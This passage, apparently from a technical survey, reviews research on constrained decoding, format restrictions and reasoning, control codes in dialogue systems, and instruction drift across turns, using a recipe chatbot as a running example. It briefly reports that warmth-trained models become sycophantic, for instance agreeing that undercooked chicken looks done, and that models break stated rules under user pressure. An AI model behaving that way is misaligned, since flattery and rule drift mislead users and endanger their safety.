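Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, starts as ordinary masking and learns from its own samples. After each sample, it records how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimates of $c$ accordingly. In the cream example, after one order for cookies, ASAp has recorded that only 1% of what follows "double" is valid. On the next attempt, "double" gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 and "heavy" still gets 0.1 × 1, so the model picks "heavy" 92% of the time. With enough samples, the estimates converge to the true values. But the first sample is no better than plain masking, and the recipe chatbot needs only one order form per conversation. *AdapTrack* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found that ASAp came much closer to the model's own distribution than plain masking did on only one of four datasets, the one with binary strings.

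Sequential Monte Carlo works on several drafts at once. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, introduced it for steering language models, and Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed it further. The software repeats three steps:

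1. It extends each draft by one masked token.
2. It multiplies the draft's weight by $Z_i$, the share of probability that the mask left in place.
3. It redraws the set of drafts in proportion to their weights, so that promising ones get copied and poor ones disappear.

Suppose nine of ten drafts begin with "double" and one with "heavy". At the next step, each of the nine gets a weight of 0.01 and the tenth gets 0.9, which is 91% of the total weight and the correct share. However, there is a 35% chance that all ten drafts begin with "double", leaving no better draft to copy.

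The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing a half-written program. Loula and colleagues tested these parts separately, using ten drafts and models with 8 billion parameters. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| Task | Model alone | Mask | Mask and corrected weights | Full method with extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a robot's goal in a planning language | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
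| Designing drug-like molecules | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Writing database queries | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Correcting the distortion improved results by at most 0.04. Most of the improvement on the first two tasks came from the extra checks, such as simulating the plan to see whether it reached the goal. Loula and colleagues point out that distortion may be a larger problem in ordinary prose, where earlier work found more of it. The extra checks rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but the model still has to write ten drafts.

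*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that reduces the computation at each step. It draws a token from the model's own probabilities and checks only that token. If the token breaks the rule, the method removes it from the candidates and draws again. This gives the same result as masking but avoids checking the whole vocabulary, so it works with any rule that a program can test. It is fastest when the model already tends to follow the rule.

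Sequential Monte Carlo also needs $Z_i$, which this shortcut no longer provides. The software therefore continues until it has found a second valid token, and estimates

$$\hat{Z} = \frac{1-\psi}{n+1}$$

where $\psi$ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success and $n$ is the number of rejections in both rounds. Suppose that after "heavy" a single forbidden token has the remaining 10% of the probability. The estimate is then 1 in 81% of cases, 0.5 in 9% and 0.45 in 10%, which averages exactly 0.9. In tests on five kinds of task, including database queries and JSON, Lipkin and colleagues report better speed and accuracy than existing methods.

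Newer work tries to avoid generating many drafts. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the model to do well under the grammar. The reward combines how likely the output is given the input with how well the input can be reconstructed from the output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this scored 9.8 points higher on average than masking and picking the most probable token at each step, and it took no longer to run. On two of the tasks, it matched or beat sequential Monte Carlo, which generated ten times as much text. However, it only works if the builder can train the model. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) proposes a lightweight correction based on the parser, the program that already tracks the grammar.

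Customers of a hosted model usually can't use any of these methods, but they can change the prompt. If the prompt includes the product list, the model will probably give "double" a low probability from the start, and the mask will have little to remove.

### The dispute over format and reasoning

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models reason significantly worse when they have to answer in formats such as JSON. They compared a JSON mode, a written request for a format, and a two-step method in which the model answers freely and the answer is then converted. The two-step method did almost as well as free text. Restriction helped on some classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few options. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode on DDXPlus, a test of medical diagnosis.

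The most striking drop was on Last Letter, a task in which the model joins the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B scored around 70% in free text and under 10% in JSON mode. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, a reply from .txt, a company that sells structured generation, traced this result to the prompt. The JSON version told the model to "use the tool" but did not mention JSON or name the fields. Kurt wrote a prompt that described the fields and gave a worked example, then ran it with and without enforcement:

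| Task | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 77% | 78% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 41% | 44% |

The criticism of the prompt is convincing, but the evidence that structure improves reasoning is weaker. Last Letter had 150 questions, so four points is six answers. Kurt's schema also required exactly four capital letters, which ruled out some wrong answers. The scoring method mattered more than either side's format. When Kurt rescored one set of Tam and colleagues' stored free-text answers, accuracy was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with the language model Tam's team had used to extract answers, and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

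*CRANE* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why some formats should reduce accuracy. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and it solves harder problems by writing out intermediate steps. A grammar that permits only the final answer removes those steps. Adding grammar rules that permit them restores the model's ability to solve harder problems, and CRANE's method raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points on tests of symbolic math and logic.

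Schall and de Melo (2025) found in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* that the effect also depends on training. Across 11 models, those without instruction tuning often improved under constrained decoding. Instruction-tuned models often got worse at generating text, though they remained stable on classification. The mask pushed them away from their usual phrasing toward structured text that they assigned lower probabilities. Good results required prompts adapted to the format and enough worked examples.

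### Separating the prompt from the mask

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on competition math, graduate-level science and logic puzzles in four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). They used the same prompts with and without a mask, which separates the cost of asking for a format from the cost of enforcing it. These are averages for seven of the models, with changes in percentage points:

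| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For models with public weights, most of the loss came from requesting the format. When the prompt included both the grammar and examples, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Structured answers also tended to be shorter, by a median of 162 tokens, and models were most likely to go from a right answer to a wrong one when the format greatly changed the answer's length. The request alone did not lower scores for the three newest hosted models.

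The mask greatly reduced accuracy in one case. GPT-5.4 nano handled masked JSON well, but its math score fell from 88.9% to 29.5% when a mask enforced XML. The model filled the answer field with phrases like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and never did the calculation. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model's training for structured output had covered only JSON.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) go further in *Constrained Decoding* and prove that a mask can't reduce accuracy under certain conditions. The prompt, format and reasoning must be the same with and without the mask, the correct answer must satisfy the rule, and an answer in the wrong format must count as wrong. By the formula for $q(x)$, masking divides the correct answer's probability by numbers no greater than 1, so it stays the same or rises.

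This is compatible with the distortion described earlier. In the cream example, masking raises the probability of the correct order from 9% to 10%, but it also raises the probability of ordering cookies from under 1% to 90%. Without the mask, most attempts would have produced an unlisted product, and the software could have detected this and tried again. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes this danger in small models as "wrong answer, valid schema". The proof is about a single attempt, so it doesn't show that masking is better than checking and trying again.

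Nguyen and colleagues tested open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, letting each model reason freely and constraining only its answer. On Last Letter, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 86.8% to 89.9% when the answer was plain text and from 89.6% to 91.6% when it was JSON. Most of the gains came from rules about the answer itself, such as "exactly four letters", rather than from enforcing the format.

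*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. The mask's effect varies so much between models that a builder has to measure it on the one they plan to use. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that masked answers are often also shorter, which complicates the comparison, so it adds a third condition in which the model has no mask but must stop after one line.

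*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) is the most relevant test for the recipe chatbot's order form. It compared prompts alone with an enforced schema for taking food orders. Adding the schema barely changed the share of orders with the right meaning, which went from 83.0% to 81.3% for gpt-oss-120b and from 31.3% to 30.7% for Qwen3-30B. However, it reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B accepted an unsafe order, from 13.3% to 8.3%.

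### The order and number of fields

If a form puts the answer field before the reasoning field, the model has to commit to an answer before writing any reasoning. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) attributes part of the loss observed by Tam and colleagues to this ordering. The reasoning field should therefore come first.

Hengxin Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested GPT-4o on hard competition math. The model scored 56% in free text, 59% with a simple JSON form that included a reasoning field, and 17% with a form that had room only for the answer. GPT-4o mini fell from 60% to 10% when it had to respond with a tool call, because it wrote only the call and skipped the reasoning.

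Too many fields can hurt as well. Fan also used a long form with separate entries for the known values, the approach, and each step with its verification. As a control, another prompt asked for the same content in ordinary prose:

| Model | Free reasoning | Same content in prose | Long JSON form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
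| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

No mask enforced the schema here, so the losses come from the request and the layout. Much of Haiku's loss came from the 2,048-token limit, which cut off 49% of its JSON answers. Raising the limit to 8,192 brought its score up to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini's answers all fit within the original limit, and raising it barely helped. Even a strong model may lose accuracy on problems near the edge of its ability. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on the AIME math competition, although with 133 problems the difference could be due to chance.

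### Write freely first, then restrict the final part

Estimates of the damage a mask does vary, but the studies mostly support the same remedy, which is to let the model reason in free text and restrict only the final answer. In Fan's tests, this raised Haiku's score from 54% to 82%, compared with 89% for free reasoning. Lee and colleagues had open models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly worsened them in two. Letting the model think before a structured answer improved results in 43 combinations but worsened them in 11.

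Letting the model write a free draft first also reduces the distortion, because it makes a valid ending more likely before the mask applies. If the model has just written "The shop has heavy cream, so I'll order that", it will almost certainly begin the item with "heavy". In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), a draft followed by masked JSON raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on school math problems from 15% to 39%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's from 49% to 74%.

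A second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) avoids this by switching the mask on within a single response, when the model produces a trigger token. Nguyen and colleagues found that the switch added fewer than 15 tokens, but the guarantee then holds only if the mask switches on. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) warns that a model which reaches its token limit while still reasoning leaves an empty answer. A model that skips the reasoning may also never produce the marker that starts the mask, leaving its whole answer unconstrained. Applying the mask from the first token, while also allowing the marker that opens the reasoning, prevents this second failure.

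A simple order, such as a liter of milk, leaves the model almost nothing to work out. Reasoning models already work things out in their thinking, which Anthropic's schemas don't constrain. A separate draft is therefore most useful for a small model without a thinking phase, or for an order that takes some working out, such as how much flour to buy for a doubled recipe.

### Replies that people read

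In a conversation, the whole reply is the answer, so there is no separate final part to restrict. Lee and colleagues' results on writing suggest that such replies are better left free of demanding formats. They gave models 500 writing tasks and had another model judge the quality. Asking for the text as a LaTeX document lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 56.7% to 49.9% and GPT-5 nano's from 61.7% to 56.9%. The scores stayed low after the researchers stripped out the markup, so the prose itself had become worse. Thinking first did not solve the problem, but writing the text freely and formatting it afterward recovered most of the loss for these two models. LaTeX is an extreme case, and one numbered step in a cooking message is unlikely to cause the same loss.

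Word bans can distort a reply in the same way as a product list. With "simply" banned, the mask still allows "sim" but then blocks "ply". The model may continue with "mer", turning "Now simply stir in the cream" into "Now simmer". The sentence is still grammatical, but the beginner gets the wrong instruction. A ban on a few rare words seldom causes this, because the model usually gives those words almost no probability.

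Limiting the chatbot to a fixed list of easy words is riskier. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a rule against words longer than five letters. A model can follow it as far as "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and then has no good way to continue. Sequential Monte Carlo can drop such a draft early. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the method with small models to produce text for language learners.

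A simpler method for the recipe chatbot is to check each finished reply for banned words and length, and to retry if it fails. This is rejection sampling, so the replies that pass keep the relative probabilities the model gave them, and no rule interferes mid-sentence. But the software can't show the user any of the reply until the model has finished writing it.

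## Control codes tested in open-ended conversation

Most of the experiments described so far score one text at a time. Between 2019 and 2021, a few research teams put control codes and weighted decoding into chatbots, and some of the teams had people talk to them. The chatbots were weak by today's standards, so their scores are only of historical interest. But the conversations revealed problems with the controls that tests on single texts had missed, and several of these problems have reappeared in tests of current models.

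### Twenty-eight versions of one chatbot

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) describes the largest of these experiments. It used PersonaChat, a task in which two strangers each receive a few invented facts about themselves, such as "I'm left handed", and chat to get to know each other. The team started from a small model trained on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and replies. They tried to control four attributes: repetition, question-asking, specificity (how rare the words are) and relatedness to the partner's last message. For each attribute they tried both conditional training and weighted decoding.

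This produced 28 versions of the chatbot. More than 100 online workers tested each version. Each worker chatted with it for six turns, then answered questions about eight qualities, including how engaging the chatbot was, how well it listened and how human it seemed. Most answers were on a scale from 1 to 4.

The simplest control, a penalty on repetition, brought the biggest improvement. In the uncontrolled model's replies, 47% of the two-word sequences had already appeared in its own earlier messages, compared with 5% in dialogues between people. Weighted decoding with a penalty on such repeats cut the figure to under 1%, and the average engagingness rating rose from 2.35 to 2.89, compared with 3.31 for human partners. A test of first replies would have missed this problem, because the model has no earlier messages to repeat at that point. Conditional training did not help, because the training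 data contained too few repetitive replies for the model to learn what the label meant.

The best version, which also controlled question-asking, scored 3.1. This matched the winner of a recent chatbot competition, which had trained on about twelve times as much data. Larger models since then mostly don't repeat themselves in this way, but the other three attributes remain instructive.

### Setting how often the chatbot asks a question

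The recipe chatbot should ask a question in about half its replies. See and colleagues built this kind of control with eleven codes, numbered 0 to 10. They sorted the training examples so that 30% of the replies under code 3 contained a question mark, 40% under code 4, and so on. One code applied to a whole conversation, and the model determined which replies contained a question.

An alternative, suggested in an earlier section, is to draw a code at random before each reply. This gives the software tighter control of the proportion, but it can force a question at a bad moment, such as just after the user reports a grease fire. A code for the whole conversation lets the model wait for a better moment.

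The codes worked well on their own, varying the share of replies that contained a question from 1.4% to 97.7%. Weighted decoding was much cruder because it could only reward or penalize individual question words. A penalty on "how" also discouraged statements like "I'm learning how to knit", and a large reward produced replies like "Who? When? How?"

Then the team switched on the repetition control, and the highest setting fell from 97.7% to 79.7%. Many questions start with the same words, such as "do you" or "what is", and the penalty made those openings hard to use twice. To fix this, the team stopped applying the penalty while the model was writing and used it only to choose among finished drafts. The rate of questions rose to 99.5%, but the share of repeated word pairs also rose, from 1.3% to 7.6%. (All these rates come from replies to dialogues in the dataset, not from the live chats.)

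A recipe chatbot could easily run into the same conflict. If it ends each step with "Tell me when you're ready", a rule against repetition will push it toward increasingly strange wordings of that request.

### Side effects of a trained code

Specificity shows how much the choice of method matters. See and colleagues measured the rareness of a word $w$ on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$r(w) = \frac{\log(R/c_w) - m}{M - m}$$

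Here $R$ is the number of replies in the dataset, $c_w$ is the number that contain the word, and $m$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest values of $\log(R/c_w)$ in the vocabulary. Suppose the recipe chatbot's dataset has 50,000 replies, of which 1,000 contain "salt" and 5 contain "deglaze". If the most common word is in every reply and the rarest is in only one, "salt" scores 0.36 and "deglaze" scores 0.85. A reply's specificity is the average score of its words.

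Raising specificity also changed how often the chatbot asked questions, although nobody had asked for that:

| Control setting | Specificity | Replies with a question |
|---|---|---|
| Trained code 0 | 0.148 | 48.8% |
| Trained code 4 | 0.192 | 29.5% |
| Trained code 7 | 0.216 | 16.5% |
| Trained code 9 | 0.246 | 8.5% |
| Weighted decoding, weight 4 | 0.212 | 45.5% |
| Weighted decoding, weight 6 | 0.255 | 39.4% |

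Trained code 7 and a decoding weight of 4 gave almost the same specificity, but replies generated with the trained code contained only about a third as many questions. This is probably because small talk in this dataset is full of questions in plain words, such as "What music do you like?", so the replies labeled as highly specific contained few questions. The model learned to associate high specificity with asking fewer questions. Weighted decoding changed word choice more directly and affected the number of questions less.

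Control can also make a reply fit the conversation less well. *Investigation of Sentiment Controllable Chatbot* (Lee, Ho and colleagues, 2020) compared four ways of making replies more positive, each on two Chinese datasets and one English one. Thirty graduate students rated the replies, and in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and dataset, they found the controlled replies less coherent with the user's message than the uncontrolled ones. The model that received a sentiment score as a kind of control code was very good at sounding positive, but its replies were often less relevant. A model trained by reinforcement learning did better on coherence overall, probably because its reward included coherence as well as sentiment.

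### What training could not teach

Conditional training failed to control how closely a reply related to the partner's last message. See and colleagues labeled each training reply by its similarity in meaning to that message, but the model learned only a very weak connection between the label and what it should write. Unlike the presence of a question mark, relatedness depends on both the message and the reply, and this small model could not learn it from a label.

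Weighted decoding could force relatedness, but replies broke down when the weight was too high. Asked whether it often goes to get coffee, the uncontrolled chatbot answered that it did when it wasn't playing the piano. With a weight of 5, it answered, "I do, usually at starbucks." With a weight of 11, its reply trailed off into a list of drinks. Extreme weights for specificity caused similar problems. Told that the partner was studying law, the chatbot answered "Oh" at a weight of −5 and produced a jumble of words from several languages at a weight of 10. The trained codes covered a narrower range of specificity, but the sample replies all made sense.

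The team checked 100 replies and judged that a relatedness weight of 5 made the chatbot less likely to ignore its partner. But the online workers rated that version a slightly worse listener than the one without the control, and its score for making sense fell from 3.70 to 3.41. See and colleagues suspect that the workers minded slightly odd replies more than the researchers did, and minded dull, unrelated ones less. A designer who tunes the recipe chatbot by reading its replies could similarly misjudge what its users will mind.

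### The best setting depends on the question

People asked a question in 28.8% of their messages in the dataset. It would seem natural to aim for that rate, but the online workers liked a chatbot that asked far more. These are the average ratings before the researchers adjusted for strict and lenient raters:

| Code | Replies with a question | Engaging (1–4) | Listening (1–4) | Making sense (1–4) |
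|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.92 | 3.29 | 3.56 |
| 1 | 17.3% | 2.94 | 3.32 | 3.63 |
| 4 | 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.37 | 3.63 |
| 7 | 65.7% | 3.07 | 3.23 | 3.53 |
| 10 | 79.7% | 2.90 | 3.12 | 3.59 |
| 10, with the fix | 99.5% | 2.84 | 3.18 | 3.52 |

The chatbot version rated most engaging asked questions in 65.7% of its replies, while the version rated the best listener did so in 48.9%. The exact best rates are uncertain, because individual ratings of engagingness varied by about 0.9 points and each version had a little over 100 raters, so a difference of 0.1 could easily be chance. It seems safer to conclude that no single rate was best on every measure.

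Also, only 11.9% of raters said that the chatbot with a question in nearly every reply asked too many. This may be partly because the task was to get to know a stranger. Someone in the middle of cooking would presumably lose patience sooner, so the recipe chatbot's makers shouldn't copy either figure.

The results also depended on how raters were asked. On the four-point scale, versions with more specific vocabulary seemed hardly more interesting than the version with only repetition control. But when workers read two conversations side by side, they found the more specific chatbot more interesting in 75.5% of comparisons at a weight of 4 and 84.1% at a weight of 6. Although a weight of 6 did better on interest, See and colleagues found that a weight of 4 was more engaging. At a weight of 8, the replies were often nonsense and the ratings fell sharply.

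### From two styles to 217

*Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these methods could handle a large set of 217 styles, ranging from "Sympathetic" to "Pompous". It used a much bigger model, with 2.7 billion parameters. The labeled examples came from conversations about pictures, and a chatbot trained on them referred to pictures that weren't there. The team therefore used those conversations only to train a classifier, which labeled four collections of ordinary dialogue. The team then trained the chatbot on that dialogue.

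They compared this code-trained chatbot with PPLM, which steers a finished model with a classifier while it writes. The first test had two classes, very positive and very negative film reviews:

| Test | Pure chance | PPLM | Code-trained model | Time per reply, PPLM | Time per reply, code-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes | 50% | 76.7% | 82.2% | 69.4 s | 3.0 s |
| 217 styles | 0.5% | 1.7% | 7.1% | 45.6 s | 1.7 s |

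PPLM came close to the code-trained model on two classes but was not far above chance on 217 styles, and each reply took about 27 times as long. The two-class result also overstates the effect of steering, because the method included generating ten texts and keeping the one the classifier scored highest. Choosing the best of ten without steering gave 73.3%, while steering a single text gave 66.7%.

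When people wrote replies in a given style, the classifier identified that style correctly only 13.0% of the time. This probably hurt PPLM more than it hurt training on labeled replies, because PPLM depends on the classifier's judgment of each unfinished sentence, whereas some labeling errors cancel out over a large number of training replies.

A low score therefore doesn't mean the chatbot usually missed the style. Many of the 217 labels are near-synonyms, such as "Sympathetic", "Compassionate" and "Empathetic", and a reply that suits all three counts as wrong for two of them. In the comparison with PPLM, each reply also had to start with three words that a person had written in some other style. Without that requirement, the code-trained chatbot matched the requested style 11.7% of the time. On the picture conversations it reached 17.2%, higher than the 13.0% for people's own replies. The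 chatbot had apparently learned the features the classifier uses to identify each style, which may not be the ones a reader would use.

Smith and colleagues therefore had people chat with the bot and guess its style from five options. One version had seen labels on all its training examples and another on 75% of them:

| Version | Correct guesses | Humanness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on all examples, code given | 41.3% | 3.86 |
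| Labels on 75% of examples, code given | 34.9% | 3.77 |
| Labels on 75% of examples, no code | 18.2% | 4.10 |
| No labels in training | 14.2% | 4.06 |

Random guessing would give 20%, so people could clearly perceive the styles, but they still guessed wrong more often than right. The test also used ten of the most common styles, none of them negative. Across all the styles, the chatbot was much better at those frequent in its training data, with a correlation of 0.66. The codes made the chatbot seem less human, though the drop was statistically significant only for the version with 75% labels. Ratings for empathy, relevance and engagingness did not change significantly.

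Some of the samples show why a styled chatbot might seem odd. When its partner said they were in medical school, the "Businesslike" chatbot replied that it had studied business administration and hoped to become a CEO. The code had affected what the chatbot claimed about itself as well as its tone. A recipe chatbot with a "Maternal" code might likewise claim to have children.

### Keeping a chatbot to its source

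For the recipe chatbot, keeping to the recipe matters more than having a personality. *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues, 2021) used control codes to keep replies faithful to a source text. The data came from conversations in which one person answered another with the help of passages from Wikipedia. The answers often strayed from the passage. In the training data, 44% were in the first person, and a classifier judged only 23% to be fully supported by the passage.

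The team labeled every training reply in three ways:

- whether it used words like "I" or "my"
- whether the share of its words that came from the passage was low, medium or high
- whether a classifier judged that its content followed from the passage

When the chatbot was in use, the codes always asked for no first person, many words from the passage and full support. The team also tried resampling, in which the software requests up to ten replies and stops at the first that passes all three checks. Raters then scored 100 replies from each version from 1 to 5, with three raters for each reply:

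| Version of the T5 model | Faithful to the passage | Objective | Relevant to the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.66 | 2.82 | 4.84 |
| Codes | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.66 |
| Resampling | 4.14 | 3.82 | 4.77 |
| Codes and resampling | 4.42 | 4.30 | 4.82 |

The codes made replies much more faithful and objective but slightly less relevant. Resampling alone had less effect, perhaps because the uncontrolled model often failed to produce an acceptable reply in ten attempts. The raters judged single replies to existing conversations, so the study doesn't show how people would feel about talking to such a chatbot.

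Here the controls reinforced one another. In a separate test, the code for avoiding the first person, used without the other two codes, raised the share of replies supported by the passage from 44.4% to 65.1%. The source rarely contains personal remarks, so avoiding them also removes unsupported claims.

When a user said that even riding a bike was hard, the controlled version of another model, GPT-2, recited a sentence about unicycles in mountain biking. When asked whether the boxer George Foreman had invented the grill named after him, it answered yes and then gave the real inventor's name from the passage. That answer was wrong even though almost every word came from the source. A recipe chatbot with such codes might fail in a similar way, responding to "Can I use oil instead?" by repeating that the recipe needs 50 grams of butter.

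Rashkin and colleagues also trained a model without codes, using only the roughly 12,000 replies that met all three standards. On the automatic measures, it did about as well as the model with codes. Codes are useful when someone will want to change the setting later. If the recipe chatbot should always stick to the recipe, its makers can remove the bad examples from the training data instead of using codes.

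### The same problems in current models

Builders now usually ask for a style in the prompt, and models are far better at producing it, but the side effects remain. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested twelve styles that researchers often request, using GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B. Another model compared each styled reply with a neutral one and picked which showed a given quality more strongly. A win rate of 50% means the request had no effect on that quality.

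Replies with a request to be concise won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness. The obvious remedy is to ask for both qualities, but with Llama 3 8B this failed:

| Request to Llama 3 8B | Win rate on concision | Win rate on expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 81% | 28% |
| Expert | 48% | 71% |
| Concise and expert | 48% | 71% |
| Concise, with activations steered toward expertise | 37% | 66% |

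Asking for both expertise and conciseness had the same result as asking only for expertise. Other pairs of traits worked well together. Asking Qwen3-8B only to be polite gave it a win rate of 70% on politeness and 44% on efficiency. Asking it to be both polite and efficient raised those rates to 98% and 64%.

GPT-5-mini showed only weak side effects on practical tasks, so the problem may be smaller in stronger models. The judging model also tended to rate longer replies as friendlier and more empathetic, which could partly reflect a bias toward length. Even so, the recipe chatbot's makers should expect a 60-word limit to conflict somewhat with a warm tone.

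Rule-based measurements give similar results without a model as judge. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts and used formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each text becomes a point with four coordinates between 0 and 1. If $z_0$ is the original text, $\hat{z}$ the rewrite, and $d_\perp$ the part of the change at right angles to the requested direction, the side effect is

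$$\text{side effect} = \frac{\lVert d_\perp \rVert}{\lVert \hat{z} - z_0 \rVert}$$

Suppose a designer wants a recipe step to be easier to read but equally formal. If the rewrite lowers difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.4, the total change is 0.5, and the side effect is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The best model in the main test, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median side effect of 0.718, which corresponds to a change about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. Larger and newer models judged better how much to change, but their side effects were hardly smaller.

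Harder texts are often more formal, and Llama 3.3 70B missed its target by more when asked to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions (0.535) than when asked to move them together (0.404). More detailed prompts did not solve the problem. Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to hit the target on both. Its average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, though some side effects remained.

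Side effects can involve accuracy as well as style. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth also makes models more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with the user. For example, a warm cooking chatbot might agree too readily that pink chicken looks done. The instructions for making replies warmer required all factual details to stay the same, so careful wording of the examples is apparently not enough to prevent this effect.

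Fewer recent studies test whether control still weakens as the number of styles grows. The closest is *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), which had current models rewrite users' messages in the voices of over 740,000 invented people. The models were simulating users rather than acting as chatbots, but the task was again to write in one of many styles. A judging model rated 96.6% of the rewrites as keeping the user's intent and 67.1% as taking on the intended style. The models nearly always followed instructions about emoji, but followed those about punctuation and capital letters only moderately well. Messages became longer for invented people who write at length, but barely shorter for those who write briefly.

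Doan and colleagues also compared describing a style in a sentence or two of free text with listing separate settings for things like punctuation, abbreviations and typing errors, much like control codes in the prompt. The judge preferred the list for matching the style, and both kept the intent equally well. An explicit limit of two chatty touches per message, such as a greeting or an emoji, was the most effective way to stop the models from overdoing a style. The recipe chatbot's designer could similarly allow one encouraging phrase per step instead of asking for "moderate warmth".

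The two studies of side effects used single replies or rewrites, with no live partner. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested whole conversations, giving three chat models a default, sarcastic or cold persona for 100 consecutive user messages. But DeepSeek-V3, one of the three models, wrote the user messages in advance, so no user could object to the sarcasm or answer a question the chatbot had just asked.

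## Keeping a control in force over many turns

An instruction that shapes a chatbot's first reply may have much less effect on its twentieth. Researchers call this drift. It matters for the recipe chatbot because cooking one dish can take thirty messages, and a beginner needs short, plain steps at the end as much as at the start.

### Why an instruction loses its effect

One reason is that the instructions become a smaller part of the prompt. Suppose the recipe chatbot's instructions take up 300 tokens and each exchange adds 100. Not counting the recipe itself, the instructions make up 94% of the prompt before the first reply and 14% before the twentieth.

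*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affects attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In a small Llama 2 model, the instructions' share of attention stayed roughly level while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If the growing text were only diluting the instructions, their share would have fallen steadily with every token, so the other party's messages seem to reduce it more than the chatbot's own text does. Li and colleagues showed that attention and compliance fall together, but they present a causal link between the two as a hypothesis.

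The model also imitates its own earlier replies, which serve as examples of how the chatbot writes. If one reply runs to 90 words, the next is more likely to be long too. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found errors and quirks of style spreading this way in real conversations. One user asked for a program that used the method UMAP, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model introduced a bug by copying a UMAP setting from the old program, which was still in the prompt. The new program was correct when the old one was left out of the prompt.

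Users also pull a chatbot away from its instructions. When Li and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot with different instructions talk to each other, the copy they were testing gradually lost its own instruction and adopted its partner's. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites research that found drift was especially marked in conversations with vulnerable users.

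*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) provides the best evidence that drift is not just forgetting. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote research proposals under five to eight fixed rules while a simulated user made demands such as "Make it more novel". When asked, the models could restate the rules almost perfectly, but their proposals often departed from them. GPT-5.4 did best, stretching or breaking a rule in 7.9% of runs when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge and 42.1% when GPT-5.4 judged itself. Most of these departures were mild. But human raters who checked a sample found an outright violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure and 7.7% of those written in one go.

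The recipe chatbot could easily face similar pressure. A user who keeps asking "and then what?" encourages it to give several steps at once, even if the prompt still forbids that.

### How much control models lose

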